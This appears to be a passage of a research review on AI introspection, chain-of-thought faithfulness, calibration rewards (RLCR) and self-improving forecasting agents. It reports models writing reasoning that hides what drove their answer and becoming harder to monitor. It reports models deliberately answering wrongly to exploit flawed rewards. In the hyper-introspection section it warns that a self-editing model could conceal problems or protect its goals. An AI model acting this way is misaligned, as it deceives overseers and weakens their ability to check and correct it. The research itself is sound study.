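Two later studies repeated the main experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts to test the Qwen and Llama models in the table. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 to test Gemma. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure. The studies used different settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

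| Model | Reports an injection (%) | Also names the concept (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | 39.5–41.7 | – | 42.3% |

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported injections about equally often whether or not one had occurred. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability to tell the difference during a stage of training that compares preferred responses with rejected ones. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusing requests made Gemma report far more injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can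 detect. How a model describes itself may therefore depend partly on what its developers trained it to say.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well models detect injections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection lowered its detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but that such a document helped Qwen-32B.

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Their next test supports this. Placing the injected word in the model's earlier reply as a clue made the model much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting the injection. *Mechanisms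 of Introspective Awareness* also found that detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate processes in different layers.

Even reports that an injection occurred need careful interpretation. At some layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real, because at the better layers Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of the absurd claims.

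Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials in which, instead of injecting a concept, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they still failed to tell the first two apart. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to report neither. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original test cannot show that models introspect, which leaves open whether they can.

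Lindsey found some contrary evidence. He injected a concept while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often both copy out the sentence correctly and name the concept. This suggests that Claude can keep an injected concept separate from the text it reads. But Singh and colleagues used different models and a different task, and nobody outside Anthropic could run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

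Part of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues require an internal state that represents another of the model's internal states. They point out that a model could reliably report tampering without one, by following a simple rule that triggers whenever its activations become unusually large. Lindsey also includes such a representation among his criteria, but says his evidence for it is indirect. A self-improving system could use reliable reports whether or not they meet this requirement. The more serious problem is that the reports are often wrong about the content, so the system may detect tampering without being able to identify what was changed.

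### The part of a model's processing that it can report

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of which internal states a model can put into words, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than any Lindsey tested. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. They did this by calculating how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer on average:

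J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here t is the position in the text where the change occurs, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts filters out effects specific to one context. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states that can be formed by combining a few of these patterns.

In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The model's internal pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

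The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When they replaced that part with another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did this in only 5% of trials, and even this effect vanished when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space. Some link between the J-space and the model's reports was expected, because the researchers chose the J-space for its connection with speech, but it is surprising that the rest of the representation contributed so little.

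*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example of a report that differs from the processing behind an answer. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A system that relied only on its self-report would conclude that it had taken the text for French, although the process that continued the text had treated it as Spanish.

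The results are more encouraging for reasoning in several steps. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" becomes active in the J-space, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the active contents of the J-space, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A model may therefore be better able to report a faulty intermediate step than a bad habit of recall or association. The method captures only part of this reportable content because it mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary.

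### Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to reach that answer, so it may be a better record of the model's reasoning than an explanation written afterward. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by changing the written steps, for example by adding a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed too. If a mistake in the crucial step makes no difference, the model probably did not depend on that step. Models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

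In another kind of test, the researcher asks a question with and without a cue that points to one answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the cue changes the answer, an accurate record of the model's reasoning should mention the cue. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can take an answer from a superficial cue and write reasoning that justifies it on other grounds.

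Models also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A system that learned from such reports would recognize most of the hints that misled it but few of those that helped, so it would overestimate how well it solves puzzles alone.

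Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without them. One sign is reasoning that supports the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

More capable models do not necessarily produce more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Monitorability is different from faithfulness,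 however, and a chain of thought may be accurate in what it includes but omit something important.

### Repairing a procedure the model never used

Suppose a user asks a system whether a treaty dates from 1874, and the system wrongly says yes. Its written reasoning cites a secondary source, but it actually gave that answer because the date was in the question. When the system reviews the error, it adopts a rule to check secondary sources more carefully. The rule sounds sensible and may improve other answers, but the system will still agree the next time a user suggests a wrong date, because the rule does not address the cause of the mistake.

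A system could guard against this by testing its record as a hypothesis. Here it could ask the question again without the date, and then again without the secondary source. If only the first change affects the answer, the fault is in how it responds to suggestions. This method does not depend on the model's account of itself, and researchers use it when they plant hints or alter written steps.

A more ambitious idea, known as hyper-introspection, is to give a model tools for examining its own weights and activations. Today, researchers mostly use such tools to study models from the outside. A model that had them could trace an error to a part of its network or to something in its training, rather than guess at the cause, and then propose a correction or make one itself. People could inspect the same evidence when deciding whether to accept the correction.

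The risk is that the model comes to understand itself better than its overseers do. People still cannot reliably predict the effects of changing a model's weights, so they might approve a repair without noticing its side effects. If developers rewarded models for internal states that look harmless, training could favour models that conceal problems over models that lack them. A system that could also edit itself might use its self-knowledge to protect its goals instead of correcting its beliefs.

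These dangers depend on more than the ability to inspect, since a model could diagnose its errors without permission to change anything. A system that nobody can see into is also hard to oversee. But introspection may not stay separate from the power to make changes, because developers are working on both introspection and autonomous agents and have reasons to combine them. Critics of hyper-introspection would rather put the effort into tools that help people oversee the systems they already use.

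## Models rewarded for calibrated confidence

Developers can make a model better calibrated by rewarding it during training when its stated confidence matches its results. The model doesn't have to understand its own reasoning for this to work. In 2025, Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with a method they named RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their RLCR model was much better calibrated than a model trained without the calibration reward, and almost equally accurate. This makes RLCR one of the clearest measured cases of belief formation improving separately from task capability.

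### Why a right-or-wrong reward leads to overconfidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the right answer is known, developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A guess can earn a point and never lose one, so the model learns to guess rather than admit it doesn't know.

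This reward also concentrates the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40%. A model that gives A and B in those proportions will earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while a model that always answers A will earn 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A. Measuring its credence from these probabilities will then give nearly 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

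In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trace overconfidence to the same cause. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a right-or-wrong reward and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it still got more than half the answers wrong.

### A reward for honest confidence

Under RLCR, the model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

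R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives its confidence as 60%, the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If the model gives 100%, the reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. The right-or-wrong reward would average 0.60 in both cases.

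For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, an honest model still earns more by giving a better answer. For example, switching from an answer with a 60% chance of being correct to one with a 70% chance raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

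Without the correctness term, a model could become perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it did this by giving empty or trivial answers.

Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent this. The log score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With 1 point for correctness, an honest model can expect

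p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never to zero.

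Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score gave such answers almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for the model trained with the Brier score. On ordinary questions, the log score did not cause a collapse, so the incentive to answer wrongly does not always affect the model's behavior.

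*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for avoiding the problem. A reward that encourages honest confidence also encourages accuracy as long as a right answer with confidence near zero earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both answers earn 0. If the Brier penalty counted double, the right answer would earn −1, and the model would earn more by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that when a reward fails the condition, models can learn to exploit it on practical datasets by deliberately answering some questions wrongly.

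### What the experiment found

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

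The classifier in the table is a second model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
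| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model with the right-or-wrong reward behaved much like System C in the earlier example. It stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question, so its calibration error of 0.37 matches its error rate of 37%. On HotpotQA, it was still better calibrated than the untrained model, but only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration got worse.

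RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The model had probably learned to do more than state its average training accuracy, because most of the training questions lacked a key paragraph and none of the test questions did. Still, most of the improvement in its Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from lowering its average confidence. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence on every question would have scored about 0.235. RLCR's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

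The calibration error on the other datasets was still 0.21, less than half that of the right-or-wrong model but too high for a user to rely on the stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues sampled several conflicting answers to a question from these datasets, the model's confidences often added up to more than 100%, even though at most one answer could be right.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. Asking the model rewarded only for correct answers to write an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

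In one variant, the researchers had a model imitate uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model before training it with RLCR on math problems. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects unexpectedly fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a prompt instruction against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

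### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Later studies repeated RLCR on other models and datasets, and some reported larger losses in accuracy. The table includes reruns by Ma and colleagues and by Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*. All the figures come from tests similar to the training data.

| Study | Model and training data | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
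|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
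| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, math | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons. Accuracy fell by less than one point in six of them, but by more than seven points for Llama-8B.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Training an overconfident model to favour the answers it is most confident in tends to raise its accuracy, because those answers are more often right, but it also makes the model more overconfident. This is compatible with the proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration, because the proof shows which answer and confidence earn the most reward, not that training will produce them.

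The shape of the reward may also contribute. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the right-or-wrong reward but only 0.0075 to RLCR's, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. Above 50%, RLCR rewards an improvement more than the right-or-wrong reward does. The math results of Ma and colleagues fit this pattern. RLCR did worse on the two hardest tests (32.8% against 40.0% on AIME24) and slightly better on the three easier ones. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, so that gap amounts to about two problems.

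The paper's method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy on the five math tests, with a calibration error of 0.13. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the loss.

### Better targets for confidence

Calibration can also improve while discrimination gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that during training with RLCR and two similar methods, AUROC fell even as the Brier score and calibration error improved. The models tried only a few confidence values for each question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. An extra training stage beforehand doubled the number of values and improved all three measures. *CALIBER* (2026), which has the model state its confidence both before and after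 reasoning, also begins with a separate training stage, which keeps the early estimates from narrowing to a few values.

Lee and Lee have the model report its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as in its answer, q. Their method, RL-ARC, adds a penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error outside the training domain was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and accuracy was about a point higher. But AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the model's confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

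The extra penalties may mainly make the model more cautious. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. This bias helps an overconfident model even if it hasn't learned to judge its reasoning. The results for Qwen3-8B are more encouraging because AUROC outside the training domain also rose, from 0.66 to 0.69.

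Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the right-or-wrong outcome with a graded target. They sample several answers to each question, measure how much the answers differ in meaning, and use known outcomes to convert this spread into a probability of error. The model earns a reward for stating a value close to that probability. Its calibration error was 7.2% on trivia and similar questions, compared with 15.7% for a version trained on the Brier penalty alone. On grade-school math, which neither version had trained on, the errors were 3.15% and 33.28%. AUROC was about the same for both methods. The comparison used one 7B model whose answers stayed fixed while it learned to state its uncertainty, so it does not show that the method would beat full RLCR.

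Several members of the RLCR team later trained models to give three answers at once, each with its own confidence (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*). On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, this training led the model to list more of the accepted diagnoses, and its confidence in the top one stayed well calibrated. But on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

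It is still unclear whether these results hold for larger models. Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Lee and Lee, Jenane and colleagues, and Puri and colleagues all used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A larger model might judge its answers better, but it might also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model's size partly determines whether it learns to answer wrongly on purpose.

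### Who does the revising

RLCR meets much of the definition of epistemic self-improvement. It changes how a model forms credences, the change carries over to new questions, and the evidence comes from known answers outside the model. But a training program, rather than the model, carries out the revision by comparing each confidence with the result and adjusting the weights. Researchers choose the questions, the reward and the tests. Liu and van der Schaar would call this an extrinsic loop.

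The model also keeps no record of its reasoning and doesn't check its past answers for patterns, such as overconfidence about dates. Its written analysis covers only the answer it has just given. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model could use its own record to find where it is overconfident and correct itself.

They also don't show whether the model acts on its better-calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers and gave more weight to those with higher confidence, which raised accuracy. But the reward didn't train the model to look for more evidence or decline to answer when its confidence was low.

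A model trained with RLCR also stops improving when training ends. If it later began answering questions about treaties from a less reliable source, its accuracy would fall, and it could not learn from its errors until someone trained it again.

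## Forecasting agents that learn from their own resolved predictions

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for evidence and gives probabilities for future events. It can get new feedback every week, long after its training ends. The agent commits to each probability before anyone knows the answer, and after the event it can reread its reasoning alongside the outcome, which is outside evidence that it could not have memorised in training.

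A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the agent reasoned well, since a forecast of 70% is compatible with either result. To improve, the agent needs many resolved predictions or some other way to judge its reasoning.

### One week in ForecastCompass

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that goes through this cycle every week. Its weights stay fixed while its memory, written in ordinary language, changes. The memory has a separate entry for each type of question, such as who will win a match or whether a commodity's price will pass a threshold by a certain date. Each entry contains factors that tend to matter and lessons about turning evidence into probabilities. For price thresholds, the factors include refinery outages and inventory levels, and one lesson is not to count several correlated signals as independent evidence.

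A question about a price threshold goes through six steps:

1. The agent identifies the type of question and retrieves the matching entry.
2. Without searching, it lists up to five factors to investigate. It may ignore remembered factors that don't fit the case.
3. It searches the web for information from at least a week before the event resolves, checks its reasoning against the stored lessons, and gives a probability for each outcome.
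4. After the event, the agent works through the question again, this time with later evidence. A language model compares the two attempts with the outcome and suggests changes to the memory.
5. The model summarises the suggestions from a batch of similar events and keeps only those that at least two events support.
6. The model rewrites the entry. It keeps existing factors by default and drops one only if at least two suggestions count against it.

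The system repeats the review two or three times before using the new memory on the next week's questions. Its instructions forbid storing outcomes, exact dates or conclusions about particular people and teams. The lessons therefore apply to events the agent has never seen, and revising them changes how it forms beliefs.

### How much the reviews helped

Chang and colleagues tested the agent on Prophet Arena, which uses questions from prediction markets, and FutureX, a benchmark with new questions every week. They built the first memory from an initial week and used the following week (week 1) to choose the number of review passes, so the table averages weeks 2 to 4. The frozen memory contains the lessons from the initial week without later revisions. The Brier scores use Brier's original scale of 0 to 2.

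| Model and questions | No memory | Frozen memory | Memory revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.157 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.218 | 0.197 | 0.175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.212 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.195 |

Chang and colleagues found that the gains lasted over six further weeks of FutureX, with the revised memory lowering GPT-5-mini's Brier score from 0.227 to 0.196 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.161. Both the factors and the lessons about reasoning seem to matter. In the original four weeks, the full memory scored 0.187, compared with 0.207 without the factors and 0.205 without the lessons.

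Both the frozen and the revised memory came from reviewing resolved forecasts, so comparing them measures the value of continued revision, not of review itself. It would also be useful to compare them with a memory written without seeing any outcomes, because a language model presumably already knows that refinery outages affect fuel prices, and a checklist of such facts might help even without any resolved forecasts to learn from.

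Reflexion is an older method in which an agent writes a reflection after each outcome. When the researchers gave it the same second attempts made with hindsight, its score on FutureX improved only from 0.203 to 0.198 (lower is better), while ForecastCompass scored 0.187. This is only a partial test, but it suggests that merging lessons across events helps more than storing a separate reflection for each.

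The second attempts were not very good to learn from. In the six later weeks, an agent that could use evidence from after the event scored 0.204, slightly worse than ForecastCompass did without it. Chang and colleagues suspect that hindsight makes the agent overconfident. If so, its explanation of what it should have noticed may be overconfident too.

They did not test individual lessons before adding them to the memory. When they used a held-out fifth of one week's questions to choose the number of review passes, the number that scored best did worse than another the following week, which they attribute to changes in topic. They had GPT-5.2 grade the memories for accuracy and usefulness, but this is a weak check, because many plausible rules failed Zheng and colleagues' audit.

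### Testing lessons before keeping them

*ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a forecasting agent with an editable set of lessons. After a practice forecast, a language model proposes adding, changing or removing one lesson, and the system accepts the edit only if the agent then scores better on a small pool of resolved questions. A second agent turns search results into notes for the forecaster. This second agent's instructions and tools also change, but a new version only has to run successfully on the whole pool to become available.

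On Prophet Arena, the system lowered Qwen3.5-Flash's Brier score to 0.147, from 0.206 when the model only read the search results. Without the evolving lessons the score was 0.177, so the lessons accounted for about half the improvement. On FutureX, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 41.1%, but only to 33.5% without the lessons. GPT-5.4-Nano improved less on Prophet Arena, where its score fell from 0.208 to 0.184.

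This ablation comes closer than the frozen memory to isolating the effect of reviewing past forecasts, although the lessons cover how to search as well as how to weigh evidence. With a small pool, a useless lesson can easily pass by luck. The test questions were separate from the pool, so the results support the lessons as a whole but don't show that each one helps.

### Changing the weights, the skills and the questions

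*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that changes more of itself. Each day it uses the news to write questions that will resolve the next day. A team of agents searches for evidence and stores it, and a separate forecaster reasons only from the stored evidence.

Training on outcomes changes the forecaster's weights. In one version, the forecaster gets a right-or-wrong reward for the outcome it thought most likely, and no one reviews its reasoning. The evidence stays the same throughout, so any gain must come from using it better. For two models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 1.3 points and the ranges they gave for numerical answers improved. This kind of reward made models overconfident in the RLCR experiments, and one cannot tell from accuracy whether that happened here.

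In another version, Chen and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash to imitate its own successful forecasts. The model's Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 after one round and 0.630 after a second, as the number of training questions grew from 600 to 1,000.

The skills are written advice, as in ForecastCompass, but the model that reviews the search records does not see the outcomes. Chen and colleagues hide them because a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong. The reviewer looks for helpful moves and recurring mistakes, and writes each lesson at four levels, from a specific procedure to a general principle. Skills from 88 records lowered the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.128, and the score was 0.123 with 186 records and 0.122 with 262. The weights did not change, so this comparison isolates the effect of the skills. Hiding the outcomes protects the review from hindsight, but the lessons then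 depend on the reviewer's own idea of good reasoning, which is tested only by the later forecasts.

EvoForesight also changes the questions it sets itself, writing more of the kinds it most often gets wrong. For example, it asked for the winner's total in kilograms in a weightlifting final instead of the winner's name. The same forecaster had an accuracy of 60% and a Brier score of 0.52 on the original questions, compared with 53% and 0.58 on the harder ones. A worse score on self-chosen questions can therefore reflect harder questions rather than worse judgment. Training on the harder questions gave a Brier score 1.6% lower than ordinary training did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that because the system chooses questions by error rate, it can miss overconfidence on questions it usually gets right.

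The complete system ranked first on FutureX's live leaderboard in three of four weekly evaluations. This is good evidence of forecasting skill, because nobody knew the answers in advance, but weaker evidence of self-improvement, because the rival systems differed in many other ways.

### Three months of daily feedback

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing agents improve when they receive daily feedback. It replayed the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 and asked 330 questions about events in that period. On each simulated day, an agent could search articles published up to that date and revise its forecasts. When a question resolved, the agent saw the answer and its score. A confident right answer scored 1, no forecast scored 0 and a confident wrong answer scored −1.

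GPT-5.5 did best and improved throughout, but its final accuracy was only 25%. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved over time. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus improved only when Goel and colleagues replaced the models' usual software with a version that gave them more guidance and required them to update their notes. Several agents finished with scores below zero, so they would have scored better by making no forecasts.

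The agents received newer evidence over time, so their improvement does not show that they learned from their mistakes. Without fresh articles, GPT-5.5's final accuracy was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. Removing the agents' long-term notes made all three tested models perform worse, but the notes contained evidence as well as lessons. Neither comparison measures the effect of the feedback itself.

Another experiment suggests that learning from resolved predictions helped only to a limited extent. The researchers started every agent with the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. As questions resolved, the agents learned that these forecasts were earning negative scores, yet none had raised its score back to zero by the end. GPT-5.5 also reached 31.2% accuracy when it considered each question afresh the day before it resolved, well above its result in the full simulation. Its earlier forecasts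 seem to have held it back in the simulation, or it revisited too few of them. Some agents also came to treat lessons in their own notes as established facts, which led to more overconfident mistakes.

### Learning the wrong lesson from luck

Suppose that an agent gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, and that 70% is the right probability for all of them. Only five happen. This is unlucky but not rare, since five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the agent gets

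(5 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.29,

compared with an expected score of 0.21. If it had said 50% each time, it would have scored 0.25. The agent might therefore decide to say 50% for such events in future, which would have improved its past score by 0.04. On new events of the same kind, its expected score would be 0.25 instead of 0.21, so the revision would make its forecasts worse by 0.04.

ForecastCompass requires each lesson to have support from two events, which gives little protection here. Even when 70% is the right probability, there is about an 85% chance that at least two of the ten events won't happen, so a reviewer that blamed each miss on overconfidence would usually find enough support for that lesson. The rule is better at removing odd explanations that fit only one event.

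A larger record would help more. If 28 of 40 earlier events of the same kind had happened, the combined record would be 33 out of 50, or 66%. Moving from 70% to 66% would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. But the events have to be reasonably independent. Forecasts on ten questions about one election may all be wrong because of the same polling error, in which case they provide little more evidence than a forecast on one question.

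Luck can also reward bad reasoning. An agent that gives 95% to an event with a true probability of 60% will be right more often than not, so training on successful forecasts would teach it to imitate the overconfidence. A proper scoring rule would penalise this over many events. Training on outcomes alone does not require an explanation of why each forecast failed, but it needs many more events. EvoForesight used hundreds of questions to train its weights, while the first 88 records were enough for more than half of its gain from skills.

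### Leaked answers and better searching

Researchers often test forecasters on past events and restrict the search tool by date, but the restriction can fail. In one of Goel and colleagues' trial runs, an agent with a simulated date of 30 January 2026 searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The search service returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists from the February race. Goel and colleagues therefore switched to a fixed archive of news articles.

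ForecastCompass's stored lessons for sports suggest that the agent sometimes saw evidence from after the cutoff, because they warn against using it and discuss when to treat a recorded result as settled. A leak would help the agent without memory too, but a lesson about finding authoritative records could make the agent with memory better at exploiting it. Live forecasting avoids this problem. EvoForesight uses an AI agent to look up the outcomes of its self-written questions, so a mistaken lookup would reward the wrong forecast.

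Even without leaks, an agent may forecast better because it searches better. With its skills, EvoForesight made 13% more searches and other tool calls on unfamiliar questions, and its average error on numerical answers fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. On questions that followed a familiar template, it made 44% fewer calls and was at least as accurate. Learning where to look improves how an agent forms beliefs, but it doesn't help when someone gives the agent a fixed set of documents, and it doesn't show that the agent weighs evidence any better. EvoForesight's training on stored evidence separates gains in searching from gains in weighing evidence more cleanly than most tests do.

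The size of ForeDreamer's lead also depends on the baseline. *ForeDreamer* reports results for eight other search settings, such as a different search service or number of results. The baseline agent, which simply read the search results, did better in all eight than in the main comparison. On Prophet Arena, ForeDreamer still beat it in all eight settings, but its lead shrank from 0.059 to between 0.028 and 0.048.

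### How AI forecasters compare with people

FutureX's leaderboard ranks AI systems against one another, so first place does not show that a system forecasts better than people. Goel and colleagues compared AI and human forecasts more directly, using the questions that also had a market on Polymarket, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect their combined forecast. GPT-5.5 moved towards the right answer before the market did on the Super Bowl and the runoff of Portugal's presidential election. It did much worse than the market on the Grammys and a British parliamentary by-election. Its forecast of who would become Nepal's prime minister moved in the same direction as the market but a little later, partly because its news archive did not include social media.

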